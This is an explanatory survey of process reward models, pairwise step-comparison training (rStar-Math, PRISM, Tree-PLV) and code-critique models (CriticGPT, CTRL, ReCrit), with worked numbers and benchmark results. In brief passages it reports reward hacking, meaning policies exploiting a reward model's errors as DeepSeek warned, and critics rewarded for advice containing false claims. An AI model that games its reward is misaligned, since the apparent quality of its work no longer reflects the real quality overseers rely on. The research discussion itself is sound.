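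### Labels without labellers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps automatically. A language model writes several continuations from each step, and a program checks how many reach the right final answer. If k of N continuations succeed, then

soft label = k/N, and hard label = 1 if k ≥ 1, otherwise 0.

Suppose seven of eight continuations from step 3 of solution B reach 14. The soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1. After the mistake in step 4, most continuations will reach x = 7, but one of the eight may redo the multiplication and reach 14. The soft label then falls to 0.125, but the hard label is still 1, so the dataset records a wrong step as a good one.

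People checked 160 GSM8K steps and found that 86% of the hard labels were right when each step had four continuations. Accuracy fell with more continuations because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

The labels were still useful. The process reward model got 44.5% of MATH problems right when choosing from 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. When the solutions came from a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the process reward model led both by less than two percentage points.

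Wang and colleagues also trained policies with PPO, giving a reward after every step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using the outcome reward model. Their automatic labels also worked better than PRM800K for choosing among solutions to MATH problems. Their dataset was four times as large, and its solutions were more like those in the test than the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were.

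### A step's promise and its correctness

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that labels from continuations are a poor measure of whether a step is correct. Such a label estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, which is what a value critic predicts. This can differ from the step's correctness because a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak model can fail after a correct one.

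Confusing a step's correctness with its chance of leading to the right answer matters when the step scores are combined. Suppose a solution has five correct steps so far, but the problem is so hard that only half of the continuations from each step succeed. Each step scores 0.5, and multiplying the scores gives about 0.03, although the solution still has an even chance of reaching the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for reward models trained on continuation labels, while multiplying the scores or taking the minimum worked better for those trained on human labels.

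Two tests compared the sources of labels. One was best-of-8 selection, averaged over seven sets of problems. The other was ProcessBench, a dataset by Zheng and colleagues of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there was none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on those without, so a model that accepts everything scores zero.

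| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgements, new data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the new data, the models trained on continuation labels were the best at choosing answers but clearly worse than those trained on human labels at finding mistakes. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, and none of these reward models beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. The differences in the last column are much larger.

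Best-of-N tests check only the final answer, so they don't penalize a reward model for accepting a flawed solution that reaches the right answer. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among the solutions with correct answers that Zheng and colleagues collected, experts found mistakes in 3.5% of those for GSM8K and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. Zhang and colleagues found that several published process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, so these models were behaving much like outcome reward models.

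To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the continuations and a language model judge agreed on where the first mistake was. About 40% of the solutions passed. A 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered data scored 69.3% on best-of-8 and 78.3 on ProcessBench, while an outcome reward model of the same size scored 68.9% and 38.9. The two models were trained on different data, but the comparison suggests that step labels help much more with finding mistakes than with choosing answers.

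General language models can also find mistakes if asked to critique a solution step by step. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, higher than any of the process reward models. StepWiser, a later step judge, likewise writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model of that name, then dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek also concluded that using a model to reward steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors, and that retraining the reward model complicates the whole process.

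The making of ProcessBench supports the first two objections, even for mathematics. Some models broke their solutions into fragments and others packed several deductions into one paragraph, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions into steps again before annotation. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise and could consult reference solutions, but the team still discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed. Comparing two steps may be easier than grading one, and rStar-Math and PRISM use such comparisons.

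The objection about reward hacking is plausible given what Gao and colleagues found about over-optimisation, and *VeriGate* (2026) repeats the warning for step scores. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on outcomes, without a neural reward model, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. So a developer can build a strong reasoning model without step rewards when a program can check the answers. But we can't tell from DeepSeek's account how R1 would have done with better step labels. Math-Shepherd reported gains from step rewards, but in much smaller models and compared with a learned outcome reward model, which a policy can also exploit.

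Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and step-wise supervision for other tasks. Most research on step labels, however, covers the first kind of task. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that this research is still concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a system looks up documents as it reasons, someone also needs to check whether each step follows from the passages it found. Some researchers are replacing human judgement of steps with formal tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes step checks that a program runs. These are harder to exploit but only work where somebody can write the rule.

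### Whether outcome labels are enough in theory

It seems obvious that learning from totals must take far more data than learning from step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They assume that each of a solution's H steps has a true reward and that an outcome label reveals only the sum. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards then estimate any policy's average total reward with an error of at most a constant times

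H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n).

Here n is the number of labelled solutions and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. C measures how well the data cover the new policy. It is the largest factor by which the new policy is more likely than the old one to reach a particular situation and take a particular step there.

Earlier analyses used the corresponding factor for whole solutions, which can be exponentially larger. Suppose each of ten steps is a choice between two options, the old policy picks at random, and the new policy always picks the better one. The new policy is 1,024 times as likely as the old one to produce the solution with the better option at every step, but C is only 2 if the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices.

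For a language model, however, the situation is normally all the text so far. The last step and the text before it make up the entire solution, so C is also 1,024. Step labels have the same coverage problem, so the theorem still applies, but its guarantee can be very weak for both kinds of label. The factor H^(3/2) also matters, because solutions with 20 steps need 64 times as many labels as solutions with 5 for the same guarantee and the same C.

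Jia and colleagues also analyse rewards computed from continuations. They prove that a step's advantage, the change it makes to the expected final reward, can serve as an optimal step reward. They also prove that rewarding a step with the expected final reward after it, which Math-Shepherd's soft labels estimate, can lead to a worse policy. If the chance of success starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 over three steps, the soft labels give the last step a reward of about 0.1, but its advantage is −0.8.

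The theorem assumes that each outcome label is the sum of the rewards that step labels would show. This assumption fails when a final-answer check accepts bad reasoning, as it would for about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench. That may not matter to a developer who only needs correct answers, but collecting more final-answer labels won't help one who needs sound arguments, because those labels don't distinguish good reasoning from bad when the answer is right.

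## rStar-Math and PRISM, where reasoning steps are compared in pairs

InstructGPT's labellers compared whole answers, while PRM800K's labellers graded single steps, each on its own. What to judge and how to judge it are separate choices, but the usual names for reward models describe only the first. Lambert, for example, distinguishes reward models by where in an answer they produce a score. In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a "process preference model" on comparisons between steps, so it judges steps, as in PRM800K, but learns from comparisons, as in InstructGPT.

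| | Graded on its own (pointwise) | Compared with an alternative (pairwise) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | OpenAI's outcome reward model, trained on whether final answers were right | InstructGPT's reward model |
| Single step | OpenAI's process reward model, trained on PRM800K | rStar-Math's process preference model |

In use, all four of these models score one item at a time. Only the training labels are comparisons.

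### How to build pairs of steps

For a fair comparison, both steps must follow the same earlier steps, called the shared prefix. Solutions A and B to the fraction problem in the previous section have the same first three steps. The fourth is 5x = 6x − 14 in solution A and 5x = 6x − 7, a mistake, in solution B. If seven of eight continuations from A's fourth step succeed and one of eight from B's does, Math-Shepherd's hard labels mark both steps as correct. A pairwise label avoids this error because it records only that A's step did better.

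Pairing also helps on hard problems. If two continuations succeed after the correct step and none after the wrong one, the correct step gets a low grade of 0.25 but still ranks above the wrong one. Developers can train on either grades or pairs from the same search. *o1-Coder* (2024), an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's o1 for programming, describes a pointwise loss on each step's estimated value and a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of steps.

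*Advancing Process Verification for Large Language Models via Tree-Based Preference Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model called Tree-PLV on pairs of reasoning steps. A language model proposes several next steps and writes continuations from each. It then proposes further steps from the one with the highest share of successful continuations. Two steps with the same prefix form a training pair only if their shares differ by at least 0.375, or three continuations in eight.

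This minimum gap removes many pairs that are in the wrong order by chance. Suppose eight continuations are sampled from each step, and a better step leads to the right answer 50% of the time and a worse one 30%. About 16% of the pairs that aren't tied will be in the wrong order. Requiring a gap of at least 0.375 reduces this to about 5%, but discards two-thirds of all pairs. In experiments by He and colleagues, a larger minimum gap improved the reward model up to a point, but a gap of 0.5 made it worse.

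Tree-PLV chose the best of 64 solutions that Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote for each GSM8K problem. It got 82.8% right, compared with 74.9% for Math-Shepherd and 67.6% for majority voting. With WizardMath, which is much better at these problems, there was little left to gain, and the three scores were 90.1%, 89.2% and 88.9%.

Pairwise training may not explain all of Tree-PLV's lead over Math-Shepherd, because the two were trained on different data. Self-Explore, another reward model in the comparison, also learned from pairs but scored only 72.2% with Mistral. In a separate test, comparing whole solutions worked better than grading them, and comparing steps worked best, but the test didn't include a model trained on grades for steps.

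A language model can also compare the steps itself. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model proposes several next steps, judges them in pairs and continues from the one with the most wins. This doesn't require continuations, but it depends on the model's judgement. When He and colleagues replaced continuations with a model's evaluation of its own steps, the resulting reward model was much worse.

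### rStar-Math's process preference model

Guan and colleagues, at Microsoft Research Asia, wanted models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to solve competition problems. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends promising partial solutions and updates each step's value based on the final answers it leads to. Every step includes Python code, and the search discards steps whose code doesn't run. The team ran this search on 747,000 problems in four rounds, training a new policy and a new process preference model after each round.

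The search gives every step a value, but Guan and colleagues argue that these values are too imprecise to use as grades. Even experts find it hard to say which of several correct steps is best. The values are better at separating good steps from bad ones, so at each point in a solution, the team paired each of the two highest-valued steps with each of the two lowest, making four pairs. The high-value steps also had to lead to a right answer and the low-value steps to a wrong one. The team then trained the model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

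Solutions that are identical up to the last step rarely end in different answers, so for that step the team instead paired complete correct and incorrect solutions that didn't share a prefix.

rStar-Math compares its process preference model with an outcome reward model and with a pointwise step model trained to predict the search values directly.

| Reward model | Training labels | Used for | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | GSM8K |
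|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pairs of whole solutions | Best-of-N | 82.6% | 26.7% | 55.1% | 92.3% |
| Pointwise step | Search values | Tree search | 88.2% | 46.7% | 62.9% | 94.6% |
| Pairwise step | Pairs of steps | Tree search | 89.4% | 50.0% | 65.3% | 95.0% |

The pairwise step model beat the pointwise one on all seven problem sets in the full comparison, by 0.4 to 3.3 points. The largest gap, on AIME, is one problem out of 30. This is modest but consistent evidence that comparing steps in pairs works better than scoring them individually, at least when the pointwise model is trained to reproduce noisy values.

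The much larger gap between the step models and the outcome model is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of step labels and search. The step models guided a search, while the outcome model could only choose among finished solutions. The gap also isn't evidence that training on pairs helps, because the outcome model was trained on pairs too.

Better data mattered more than the choice of loss. With the policy held fixed, accuracy on MATH was 75.2% with the process preference model from the first round and 87.0% with the one from the fourth. The first round used only eight searches per problem, which made the step values unreliable. Comparing steps in pairs makes training less sensitive to errors in these values, but it can't help when the errors put the steps in the wrong order.

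### PRISM and the bias towards accepting steps

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give another argument for comparing steps in pairs. They found that process reward models accept too many wrong steps, which they call overcredit bias. On PRMBench, a test of step-by-step judgement, the 7-billion-parameter model by Zhang and colleagues accepted about 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones.

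They attribute it partly to unbalanced training data. About 73% of PRM800K's step labels are positive, so a model that can't tell whether a step is correct minimises its pointwise loss by predicting 0.73. This explanation is plausible but unproven. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on other data, and GenPRM, one of the models compared, had the opposite problem. It rejected 74% of the wrong steps but also almost half of the correct ones.

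To show why accepting wrong work is so harmful, Agrawal and colleagues analyse best-of-N selection with a reward model that only accepts or rejects. Let p be the share of solutions that are right and α the share of wrong solutions that the reward model accepts. If it accepts every right solution, then as N grows the accuracy approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.4 and α = 0.3, the limit is 69%, however many solutions the policy writes. A reward model that rejects half of the right solutions but never accepts a wrong one has no such limit, and with N = 16 it would choose a right solution at least 97% of the time.

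However, rejecting correct solutions lowers the limit if the reward model also accepts wrong ones. A model that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects half of the correct ones has a limit of 53%.

### The two losses on one pair of steps

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps with a "step-contrastive" loss. This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to a correct and an incorrect step with the same prefix. They justify it with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

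π(correct)/π(wrong) = π_ref(correct)/π_ref(wrong) × e^((r_correct − r_wrong)/β).

The policy's relative preference for the two steps depends only on the difference between their scores, so the reward model only has to get that difference right.

In their example, a correct step scores 0.85 and a flawed step, which contains a subtle arithmetic error, scores 0.80. They contrast this with a pair in the wrong order, where the correct step scores 0.40 and the flawed step scores 0.45. The pointwise loss is −ln(correct score) − ln(1 − flawed score), and the pairwise loss is −ln σ(correct score − flawed score).

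| Correct step | Flawed step | Pointwise loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.163 + 1.609 = 1.772 | 0.668 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.916 + 0.598 = 1.514 | 0.718 |

The pointwise loss is higher for the first pair, even though that pair is in the right order. Most of the loss comes from the flawed step, and the slope is 5 for that step's score and 1.18 for the correct step's. Training therefore mainly pushes the flawed step's score down. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this can also lower the scores of correct steps, because the flawed step consists mostly of sound reasoning. The pairwise loss is higher for the pair in the wrong order, and it pushes the two scores apart equally, with a slope of 0.49 for each.

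But the pairwise loss would also be 0.668 if the scores were 0.99 and 0.94. If a developer accepts every step that scores above 0.5, the flawed step passes in both cases. So the pairwise loss doesn't directly penalise false positives, which are wrong steps that the model accepts. Training with it widens the gap between the two scores, but whether the flawed step falls below 0.5 depends on where they started. PRISM gets a reasonable starting point by using a model already trained on pointwise labels.

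### What PRISM improved

To compare pointwise and pairwise losses, Agrawal and colleagues fine-tuned Zhang and colleagues' model once with each, using the same correct and incorrect steps. The original model accepted 69.34% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Pointwise training reduced this to 67.26%, and pairwise training to 61.75%. Out of about 13,100 wrong steps, the pairwise model accepted 724 fewer than the pointwise model.

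This comparison supports the pairwise loss, but it doesn't include how many correct steps each model rejected. A model can reduce its false positives just by rejecting more steps overall. In a similar run with pairwise loss, the share of correct steps rejected rose from about 4% to 7%.

The full method adds more pairs and a training schedule. PRM800K's labels yielded only about 26,000 pairs of steps with a shared prefix, so the team also used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. In the fraction problem, x = 14 would count as a wrong step straight after 5x = 2(3x − 7), although it is true. These pairs teach the model to reject steps that come too early, but they could also lead it to penalise a solver who reasonably skips some algebra.

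The schedule starts with pairs where the correct step has a large lead and moves on to closer ones. It discards pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, because they make training unstable. The main model was trained only on pairs with a lead of at least 0.1, so neither pair in the worked example would have qualified.

With all these parts combined, false positives fell to 47.13%, but the share of correct steps rejected rose to 12.69%. The net effect on PRMBench was positive, since the share of accepted steps that were correct rose from 89.4% to 91.9%. On ProcessBench, the F1 score rose slightly for GSM8K problems but fell by one to two points on the two Olympiad-level sets. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues describe the results on both benchmarks as improvements, which overstates the ProcessBench results.

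PRISM did better as a guide for other models. It improved accuracy by up to 33% in best-of-N selection and by up to 22% in a search that used its scores to choose which partial solutions to extend. It also supplied the rewards for training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. That policy scored 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% when the original reward model supplied the rewards. It improved by 1.6 points on MATH but did slightly worse on two other sets. The training results are encouraging, but they come from a single small policy, and most of the benefit was on the easiest problems.

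### What pairs leave out

Pairwise training needs at least two steps that follow the same prefix. A search produces these automatically, but a collection of finished solutions usually contains few of them. For example, PRM800K's 800,000 labels yielded only 26,000 pairs.

Pairs also don't define a score below which a step is wrong, because a Bradley-Terry score is not an absolute measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions about this too. For the same reason, comparing steps that follow the same prefix doesn't determine how a step in one branch of a search should score against a step in another. rStar-Math's pairs of complete solutions help with this. So does Tree-PLV's training, which continues each pair to the final answer and compares the two solutions at every step after they split.

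In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026), a pointwise score is the probability that a solution will reach the right answer, given the steps so far. A search can use this probability to decide that no available step is worth continuing. If all the candidate steps are bad, a model trained on pairs can only identify the least bad one.

Training has a similar gap. If every continuation from two steps fails, there is no basis for preferring either step, and Guan and colleagues excluded problems where all solutions were right or all were wrong. This removed many of the hardest problems. After three rounds, the search had solved only 62% of the Olympiad-level problems, and the team needed up to 128 searches on some of the remaining ones to reach 81%.

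Pairwise comparisons work best for choosing the next step in a search, where the candidates share a prefix and only their order matters. *MedCoast* (2026) uses them this way for biomedical questions, with a loss that also accounts for how far apart the two steps are. Pointwise labels are better for finding the first mistake in a finished solution, filtering training data or deciding when to give up, because each of these requires judging a step on its own.

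Comparing reasoning steps seems more promising than grading them in subjects where a correct step is hard to define. Tree-PLV, rStar-Math and PRISM didn't test whether people would judge steps more consistently by comparing them, because their pairs came from checkable final answers or existing step labels.

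## CriticGPT and CTRL, critics trained to give useful written feedback

The reward models described so far return numbers. A developer can tell from a low score that a program probably has a fault, but not what to fix. A critic describes the problem in words, but it is hard to reward because unit tests can't grade written criticism. OpenAI's CriticGPT learned from the ratings of people who read its critiques. CTRL, from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, learned from whether another model's program passed its tests after being revised using the critique. Both are meant to produce useful critiques, whereas Critique-out-Loud and GenRM write critiques to improve their own scores, and STEP-GRM's training compares its critiques with human ones.

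### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a forerunner of CriticGPT built at OpenAI. The models summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote critiques of the summaries. In one example, the summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game. The models learned to write critiques by imitating human-written ones, without reinforcement learning.

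Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, and found about 50% more when they had eight model-written critiques than when they worked alone. Some of those flaws might not have been real, so the team also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when labellers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

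Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model that notices a flaw can say what it is. They trained one model both to predict whether a summary had a flaw and to write critiques. They then compared two ways of choosing between two summaries of the same text. The first kept the summary that the model considered less likely to be flawed. In the second, the model criticised both summaries and a person judged how serious the criticisms were. Choosing by the model's prediction gave better summaries, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models.

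This suggests that the models detected flaws they didn't describe, which would be a serious limitation for a critic. But a model can also predict that a summary is flawed without detecting any particular flaw, for example by recognising the style of a careless writer. The gap also isn't universal, since choosing by critiques worked better for adding numbers and answering reading-comprehension questions.

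### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) covers critiques of code instead of summaries and adds reinforcement learning. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family that reads a question and a program and writes comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the code.

For most of CriticGPT's training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

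The same contractor then rated four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own explanations. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks, and how good it was overall compared with the others.

A known bug gives raters something definite to look for. When two contractors compared critiques of ordinary low-rated answers, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the noisier ratings produced a worse reward model.

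The team next trained a scalar reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained the critic against it with PPO. McAleese and colleagues don't give the reward model's loss, but they kept their methods close to ChatGPT's, and InstructGPT's reward model used the Bradley-Terry loss on rankings of this kind. So CriticGPT very probably learned to write from a Bradley-Terry-style score, even though its purpose is to express what a single score can't. It is therefore as vulnerable to over-optimisation as any other policy, for example if raters tend to like confident critiques.

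### Thoroughness and invented bugs

Critics like this fail mainly by reporting flaws that don't exist. In one of CriticGPT's published samples, a program should only open files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT correctly identified a bug, since files in "/safedir2" would also pass the check. But it also flagged opening files only for reading as a possible source of vulnerabilities, which greatly overstates the risk of a harmless choice. In another sample, at least one of its comments on an encryption program describes a bug that isn't there.

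Training can't simply reward thoroughness, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely both to catch the real bug and to invent one. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by adding a search that lets developers set the balance after training. The search forces the critic to start a comment by quoting some code, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It extends each of these with another forced comment, again sampling four continuations, and goes on for four rounds. This produces 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques. The search returns the one with the highest value of

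reward-model score + λ × number of comments.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.5 and one with four comments scores 1.1. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 1.7 and 1.5, so the search returns the shorter critique. With λ = 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.3, so it returns the longer one. The standard version of CriticGPT uses a setting that gives about four comments per program.

McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for collecting training labels, because testing each one would take a separate round of labelling and training. The search also relies on the reward model to recognise invented bugs. If the model misses one, a larger λ makes that bug more likely to reach the reader.

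### People, CriticGPT and both together

The people in the comparison were contractors from the pool that labels ChatGPT's training data, with a median of five years' experience in Python. They spent around 50 minutes on each critique. Some started from a critique by CriticGPT and could edit it, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. The programs contained naturally occurring ChatGPT errors that an earlier labeller had caught.

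| Who wrote the critique | How often raters preferred it to a person's | Thoroughness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | – | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT | 62.8% | Higher | Most |
| A person with CriticGPT | 60.4% | About the same as CriticGPT | In between |

The person helped the team mainly by removing false claims. The team invented fewer problems than an equally thorough model working alone, and no search setting let the model be as thorough as the team with as few invented problems.

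Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. Those bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data, so naturally occurring errors are a fairer test. They are easier to catch, though, because a person had already found each one. Neither test used the best human reviewers available.

CriticGPT was also useful outside code. The team ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second labellers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference may be because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. The 24% figure also means that about three-quarters of the reported problems were either wrong or too minor to matter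 much.

There is weaker evidence that such critiques produce better preference labels, which was OpenAI's reason for building the critic. In one experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard competition problem, one of which passed the tests, without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search, didn't significantly help them. OpenAI also didn't train a coding policy on labels collected with CriticGPT's help. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better policies, and note that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own into the labels.

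One of the CriticGPT team's side experiments complicates the gap that Saunders and colleagues found. The team trained classifiers to predict whether a contractor had tampered with a program. Among the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they could describe some flaws that the classifier had missed.

### How CTRL rewards advice that works

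In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human raters. The critic and the model that writes the programs both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, but only the critic changes during training. Each critique has an analysis, suggestions for improvement, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

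In the first stage, the team ran each program on its tests and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the program passed, the hint was to praise it briefly. If it failed every test, the hint was to suggest starting again. If it failed some tests, the hint contained an example with the expected and actual output. The critic used these hints to write critiques, and the team then fine-tuned it on the critiques with the hints removed.

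The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the fixed model revises the program once for each critique. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise. If two of the eight revisions pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the two successful critiques get advantages of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all eight revisions pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. Xie and colleagues had first tried PPO, but its value network gave unstable estimates of a critique's eventual reward.

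The main test was CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. All the figures below are percentages of all the problems after one revision.

| Feedback on the first program | Programs that pass | Wrong programs put right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Test results without a critique | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
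| Critique by the untrained model, which saw test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| CTRL after the first stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after both stages | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

This table contains some of the best evidence that written feedback helps more than a verdict alone. Test results alone raised the pass rate by about one point, while a critique that explained the same results raised it by almost four. After both stages of training, CTRL's critic did equally well without seeing any test results.

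The numbers in the last column look small because few programs were right to begin with. CTRL's first stage turned 3.03% of all programs from right to wrong, but only 7.88% had been right, so it broke 38% of the working programs. The untrained critic broke 23%, and the fully trained one 11%.

This matters even more when the revision is repeated. Let f be the share of wrong programs that a round of criticism fixes and b the share of right programs that it breaks. If these shares stay the same in every round, the pass rate approaches

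f / (f + b).

For the untrained critic, f is 2.5% and b is 23%, so the pass rate could never get much above 10%. For CTRL, f is 5.1% and b is 11%, so the limit is 32%. In practice, the programs that are easiest to fix are fixed first, so f falls over time. After five rounds, the pass rate was 9.2% with the untrained critic and 16.2% with CTRL.

CTRL's critic could also help a stronger model. Five rounds of its critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 25.5%, while five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques made no difference. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, however, one round of CTRL's critiques raised GPT-4o's pass rate only from 32.3% to 33.4%, while the untrained version of the same critic raised it to 35.4%.

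CTRL's reward also doesn't depend on whether the critique is true. One published sample critiques a program meant to count the substrings with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts each kind correctly and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that meet both conditions. The critique mentions a problem with the overlap, but it wrongly claims that the program misses some substrings, and it recommends checking them all one at a time. A program rewritten this way would give the right count, but more slowly. A human rater might penalise the false claim, but CTRL would reward the critique in full as long as the new program finished in time.

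Advice of this kind may help explain why more programs ran out of time after revision. Xie and colleagues report that this happened to 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's help on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the original programs. CTRL's critic also tends to prompt larger rewrites than the untrained model does, which makes it harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the advice and how much from having another attempt. In Saunders and colleagues' experiments with summaries, rewriting a summary eight times without a critique and keeping the best version seemed to work at least as well as rewriting it with a good critique. Xie and colleagues mainly compare their critic with other critics, so their results don't settle the question for code.

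### When criticism spoils a right answer

A critic does less damage if the model receiving the criticism can resist bad advice. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains that model instead of the critic. The model answers a science question, receives a stock reply that challenges the answer, endorses it or asks the model to check it, and then answers again. The stock reply contains no information about the right answer. The reward depends on both the model's first answer and its second.

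| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Under ReCrit, abandoning a right answer earns 1.6 points less than keeping it, while correcting a wrong one earns 1.1 points more than leaving it wrong. Suppose that when the first answer is wrong, a new one is right half the time. With a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model maximizes its expected reward by changing its answer whenever the first has less than a 33% chance of being right. With ReCrit's rewards, that threshold drops to about 26%.

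Xu and colleagues tested the reward on a 9-billion-parameter model, using questions from chemistry, biology and earth science. Rewarding only the final answer left accuracy after criticism unchanged at about 45%. Rewarding the change between answers, with two adjustments to the weights, raised it to 53.0%, and the share of questions where a right answer became wrong fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. The complete system scored 55.6% but turned right answers into wrong ones on 4.6% of questions, more than the original model did. The increase came with a separate model that reads the exchange and works out a final answer, so the results before that step are better evidence for the reward.

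CTRL gets some of the same protection without special weights. Its eight critiques all concern the same program, so if that program was right, a critique that leads to a wrong revision earns 0, while critiques that keep it right earn 1. ReCrit's groups, by contrast, mix right and wrong first answers, and a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a model that corrected its mistake as for one that was right all along.

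### Critiques in self-distillation

CTRL's reward is only one number per critique. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues use a critique to give feedback on every token of a solution. They build on self-distillation, in which a model writes a solution as the student, and the same model acts as the teacher with a correct solution in its prompt. The teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This provides feedback even when every attempt at a problem fails and GRPO has no difference in reward to train on.

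The teacher should assign lower probability to the student's text where the reasoning goes wrong. To test this, Maniparambil and colleagues had language models mark the errors in wrong solutions to logic puzzles and maths problems. They then measured how much putting the correct solution in the teacher's prompt changed the probability of the student's tokens just after the first error, in standard deviations relative to sound passages. On the puzzles, the change for a 1.7-billion-parameter model was +0.11, barely different from sound passages. When the prompt instead contained a critique by GPT-5.2, which had seen the same correct solution, the change was −0.62.

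They explain that finding an error requires searching for it by comparing the two solutions step by step. A model can do this while writing a critique but not while only scoring tokens. The critique's quotation from the student's work mostly determined where the teacher reacted, and its explanation determined whether the teacher moved away from the mistake.

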